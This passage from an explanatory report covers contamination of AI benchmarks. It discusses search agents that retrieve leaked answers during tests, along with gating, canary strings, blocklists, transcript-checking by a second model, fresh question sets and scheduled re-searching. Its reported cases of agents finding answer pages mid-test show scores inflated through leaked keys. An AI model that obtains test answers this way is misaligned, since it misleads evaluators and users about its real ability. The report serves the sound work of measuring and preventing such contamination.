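Wang and colleagues report that contamination inflated scores by up to 4%, with the largest effect on HLE. That figure matches the difference between the agent's overall HLE score, 24.8%, and its 20.8% on questions for which no suspicious address came up. The estimate is probably too high, because the agent retrieved an answer for only 3 of the 149 questions, which could add at most 2 points. The list of suspicious addresses also includes any with the word "test", "quiz" or "question" in them. The two groups have only about 75 questions each, so chance alone could easily produce the gap.

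A page with the question but no answer did not reliably help the agent. On four of the benchmarks, however, an agent that had found such a page was 2.5 to 6.7 times as likely to find the answer at any later step. The page may not have led the agent to the answer, since widely copied questions tend to appear online both with and without answers.

The team also tried three commercial agents on the first 100 MedQA questions. Gemini Deep Research opened pages with the question and answer for 60 of them, compared with Tongyi's 2.7% on the full set. The rate of contamination depends on the agent as well as the benchmark. Gemini scored 99% with search and 97% without, so the leaks could hardly have raised its score, but the same rate could have a large effect on a harder benchmark.

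Another agent, Valyu, retrieved no answers for MedQA, perhaps because it searches selected sources such as PubMed, a database of medical papers. But when the team tried it on PubMedQA, whose questions come from PubMed articles, it retrieved most of the answers. A restricted search tool is safe only if the benchmark's source material is outside the collection it searches.

### Keeping the questions private

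A builder can prevent both training and search-time contamination by withholding the whole test set, as long as nobody leaks it. NIST took this approach in an evaluation program announced in July 2026. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that developers cannot see the datasets, which initially cover quantum science, genomics and public-safety video.

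When a company runs a model on its own servers, testing that model gives the company every question. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a set of abstract reasoning tests, declined to run its verified tests on Claude Fable 5 in 2026 because its private questions would have been subject to a data-retention requirement. The foundation kept its questions secret, but readers did not get a verified score.

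Withholding also prevents outsiders from checking the reference answers, a serious drawback given how many errors reviewers have found in FrontierMath and SWE-bench Verified.

A compromise is to publish half the questions and withhold the rest. If the halves are equally hard, a model that does better on the public half has probably benefited from contamination. But with 500 questions in each half and a score near 50%, the difference has a margin of error of about 6 points, so the comparison can detect only large effects. Detecting a 2-point effect would take about 4,800 questions in each half.

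Gated files require users to register or agree to conditions before downloading. Gating keeps out ordinary crawlers and stops people from finding the questions by accident, but it keeps the questions off the open web only if every user keeps the file private. HLE and GPQA are gated on Hugging Face, but the copies that Perplexity's agents found were ungated uploads by other users. Wang and colleagues recommend terms of use that forbid sharing the questions, which may discourage people from uploading copies but do not remove copies already online.

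A crawler that collects an encrypted file gets unreadable text, but anyone with the key can decrypt the questions and upload them. Han and colleagues also warn that more capable agents may be able to get past simple gates and encryption.

Marker strings, often called canary strings, address training contamination. The builder puts a unique string in every file, and developers delete any document that contains it from their training data. This takes little effort and can catch copies that the builder does not know about. It works only if developers look for the string and people who copy the file leave it in. Han and colleagues found copies of HLE and GPQA with the string removed. A paper or forum post that quotes one question is also unlikely to include the string.

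### Blocking pages during a test

An evaluator who gives a model web access can block sites known to have the benchmark. This keeps the model from retrieving the benchmark from those sites, but it doesn't change what the model learned in training.

A blocklist is bound to be incomplete. Anthropic's HLE list blocks all of Hugging Face but only individual posts on X and Medium, so a new post on either site would get through. Blocking whole sites would stop such posts but also remove useful pages. The agent may then score lower because it lost legitimate sources, and the evaluator may wrongly attribute the drop to less contamination.

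Unhelpful search results can lead models away from answers they would otherwise give. *LiveBrowseComp* reports an extreme case, in which researchers gave six models a fixed library of documents for BrowseComp questions and removed every document that supported the right answer. The models solved an average of 6.2% of the questions in at least one of four attempts, compared with 26.1% when they had no search tool.

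Anthropic uses a second check to catch contamination that its blocklist misses. For HLE, one Claude model reads the transcripts of another's runs and flags any in which the other may have retrieved an answer from a page about the benchmark. People review the flagged runs and mark confirmed cases as wrong. In March 2026, Anthropic lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's best single-agent BrowseComp score from 74.72% to 74.01% after an improved check found more contamination in the model's runs.

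Marking contaminated answers as wrong is strict, since the model might have answered some of those questions without the leak. Rerunning the questions with the page blocked is fairer but costs more. Evaluators should publish their blocklist and their rule for contaminated answers along with the score, because companies with different blocklists are running slightly different tests.

Publishing full transcripts would let outsiders look for leaks that the company missed, but it can also give search engines and crawlers another copy of the questions to find. Giving auditors private access to the transcripts avoids this.

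Wang and colleagues recommend an isolated search environment, where every agent searches the same stored documents and the evaluator can check all of them for benchmark questions beforehand. This makes comparisons between agents fairer and easier to repeat, but the evaluation no longer tests how well an agent copes with the live web.

### Writing fresh questions

*LiveBrowseComp* tries to use facts too recent to appear in training data. Each of its 335 questions depends on at least one fact from the 90 days before the benchmark was built. The facts come from regularly updated sources on news, films and television, video games, software flaws, sports and earthquakes. One question asks when a flaw in an email marketing tool became public, and identifies the tool partly by comparing the flaw's severity score with that of another flaw disclosed in 2026.

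The builders avoided widely reported events, because a developer may add those to a model within days. Reviewers also looked for older pages with the same information, and dropped a question if older pages could replace every recent page it relied on.

On LiveBrowseComp, no model answered more than 2% of the questions correctly without search. With search, scores ranged from 28.0% to 43.2%, while the same 11 models had scored between 51.4% and 77.3% on BrowseComp. DeepSeek v3.2 rose from last on BrowseComp to sixth on LiveBrowseComp because its score fell only 14 points, while Seed 2.0's fell 36.

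*LiveBrowseComp* attributes the lower scores to the models' inability to rely on memory. People solved 31% of the new questions, about the same share as on BrowseComp, so the new questions do not seem harder to research. But all the models used the same search service, which may cover recent and obscure pages poorly, so some of the drop could come from the search tool. The changes in the models' ranking are also partly noise, since a score on 335 questions has a margin of error of about 5 points.

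Fresh questions protect against contamination only temporarily. The builders released the questions on Hugging Face in May 2026, a month before Claude Fable 5.1's knowledge cutoff, so that model could have been trained on the recent facts and even on the questions themselves. Once the questions are online, their freshness doesn't prevent search-time contamination either.

AI developers also write fresh tests to check their own results. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of whether models can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have already seen those flaws, OpenAI built a second version from flaws dating from June to August 2026. The model scored 39.0% on the new version, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, fell from 78.5% on the original to 5.5% on the new version.

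The 61-point drop is far larger than the contamination effects in most of the studies described earlier, but OpenAI does not show that the two versions are equally difficult. Newer flaws may be harder to exploit, for example. The GSM1k paper avoids this problem by checking that people found the new and old questions about equally hard.

Writing a new set of questions every 90 days would also be expensive, because each LiveBrowseComp question needed a trained writer, several reviewers and three people who tried to solve it. Each edition would be a new benchmark, so scores from different editions would not be directly comparable. Recent facts suit tests of web research much better than tests of physics or mathematics, which need new problems instead.

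### Searching again on a schedule

Repeating the original searches after release can show whether a question has leaked. If the builder saved the queries from the hand check, a program can run them again and report any new pages. It should also search dataset sites for the benchmark's name, because an ordinary search engine may not index the contents of a dataset file.

A reasonable schedule would be to search monthly for the first three months and every three months after that, with an extra search before any important comparison of models. The builder can check a random sample each time instead of every question. If 3% of the questions have leaked and the search detects 60% of leaks, a sample of 165 questions has a 95% chance of producing at least one hit. At six queries per question, that is about 1,000 queries, or roughly $5 at Brave's prices. A hit in the sample is a reason to search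 for the whole set.

When a search finds a copy, the builder can ask the site to remove it or restrict access to it, as Han and colleagues did for some HLE copies. This reduces later retrieval, but the question stays in any crawl that already has it. The builder should also record when each question first appeared outside the controlled file, so that evaluators can report a separate score for questions with no known copy from before a model's training cutoff.

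Replacing leaked questions keeps the benchmark useful for longer, but it makes new scores harder to compare with old ones. The builder should give each revised set a version number and test a few older models on it.

Repeated searches miss the same kinds of copies as the original search, and they also miss any copy that appears and disappears between two searches. Monthly searches would miss about two-thirds of pages that were online for only ten days, and a crawler might have collected those pages in that time.
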